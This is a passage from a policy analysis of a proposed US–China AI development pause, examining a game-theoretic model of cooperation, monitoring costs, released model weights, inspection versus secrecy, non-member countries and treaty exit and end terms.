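| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | None |
| A country needs two months to restart after finding a violation | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
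| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | None |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer. In the illustration, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Both countries then gain more from the agreement, so they are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring.

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation works until month 31.8. After that, a new violation would not succeed before the 36-month pause is due to end, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, each country's cost at the start would be 1.72, already more than the 1.5 it gains.

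A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up from six months behind. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even then, at least at first. US chip controls help keep China well short of that much compute, giving the US more time to respond.

Governments could make the window shrink more slowly by limiting chip production, which the draft treaty would allow. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop falling if compute stopped growing. But better training methods could still shorten it, so a long pause would probably also need some limits on research.

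Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, and small changes to the assumptions can move them a lot. For example, the payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but elsewhere in the model a full race carries an 80% chance. With those more extreme risks, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It can't start earlier because the leader would rather fall behind than rejoin such a dangerous race, so the follower would not fear its response.

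The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheated for all 36 months would pull ahead, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Being overtaken for a few months would matter much less if the follower could not use its lead to harm the leader.

The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. If both countries keep adding chips, a secret project will need less and less time, and inspectors will have to work faster. The AI Futures Project's proposed five-year pause would be far too long under Gan's main assumptions without cheaper monitoring or other changes.

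### What difference do released weights make?

Gan's diffusion term covers all the knowledge that passes from the leader to the follower. It doesn't measure the effect of published weights, so applying the model to them is an inference.

Published weights could give a secret project a better starting point. If they halved its gap to the leader, the simple formula above would give a catch-up time of about eight months instead of 12. Publication helps China less than most countries, because Chinese companies built most of the leading open-weight models and would have them even without publishing them. A state outside the agreement would gain more, but it would still need chips to train a successor.

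A pause would also cut off the supply of new models to distil or download. Cheats would still have a one-time advantage from weights already released, but they would get no new help while the pause lasted. The AI Futures Project argues that slower development in the United States would slow China for a similar reason. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

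But released models may be able to do some of the secret research themselves. Sixteen H200s are enough to run Kimi K3, and they calculate as fast as 16 H100s. That is exactly the draft treaty's limit, so they could stay outside a declared facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running models takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could rule out forbidden uses only if they monitored virtually all the relevant groups of chips.

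Scher and colleagues considered this a smaller problem because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is no longer safe, since researchers increasingly find that their models help them build the next ones. Sixteen chips can't train a leading model, but they could help a small team find ways to train one with less compute.

### Can countries inspect each other without exposing their secrets?

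As Gan explains, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also show a country how to attack or overtake its rival. If no level of inspection can detect cheating without creating that danger, the countries won't reach an agreement even if both would prefer one.

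Large data centres run software for banks, hospitals and armed forces, and they may hold the weights of closed models worth billions of dollars. An inspector could steal those weights or notice a weakness in the building's defences. Under the draft treaty, each country would also know where the other keeps nearly all its AI chips. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it would make the chips easier to disable after a violation, but a general responsible for protecting them might worry that it would help an enemy plan an attack.

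Gan's monitoring cost includes money and effort but not this loss of security. If governments counted that loss, they would fund less monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner or never start.

Technology could reduce the problem. Fingerprints let inspectors check data without reading it, and a sealed computer could rerun declared work and report only whether it matched. The draft treaty bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building. For sensitive military sites, it allows more automatic checks and fewer visits by foreigners. But a government could most easily hide a forbidden project at those sites, so the exception could weaken the whole agreement.

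AI may still be easier to inspect than some weapons. Inspectors don't need to know what a data centre's customers ask or what the armed forces plan to check whether it is training a large model. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out most private activity. If engineers can build equipment that detects such training and reveals nothing else, Coe and Vaynman's objection becomes much weaker. Nobody has yet shown that such equipment would withstand the intelligence agencies of a major power.

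### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between the two would therefore gain time even if no other country joined, but it would not be safe indefinitely.

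The draft treaty would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join. Like the trade restrictions in Barrett's model, this would give them a reason to join. It should work well while members control the supply, but it would do little against a country that already had enough chips, or that needed far fewer because training had become more efficient.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that if an outsider started to catch up, members would need a way to leave before they lost their lead. Finke suggests that members should give four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long.

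The draft treaty would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or destroy its larger groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. Otherwise, a country could join, build up its industry in safety and then leave to race. But the United States and China might refuse to sign a treaty with such strict exit terms. They could also ignore the terms when they left, because nobody could easily force them to comply.

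### When should the agreement end?

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to have no end date. They suggest lifting the limits after years of successful research on controlling advanced AI, once researchers broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

Past treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke looked at eight cases, including the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. None set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered what happens when one country wants to leave early.

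A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers could spend the last months collecting chips and preparing for a race. A fixed date would also weaken the threat of future punishment that can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. A panel of experts could instead decide when development was safe, but governments may not want to give outsiders that much power, and companies would have a strong motive to influence the panel.

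Finke recommends an agreement that combines a fixed term with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. At the start of the term, members would set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits on compute. The limits could then rise in steps, so that a mistake about safety would not immediately lead to an unrestricted race.
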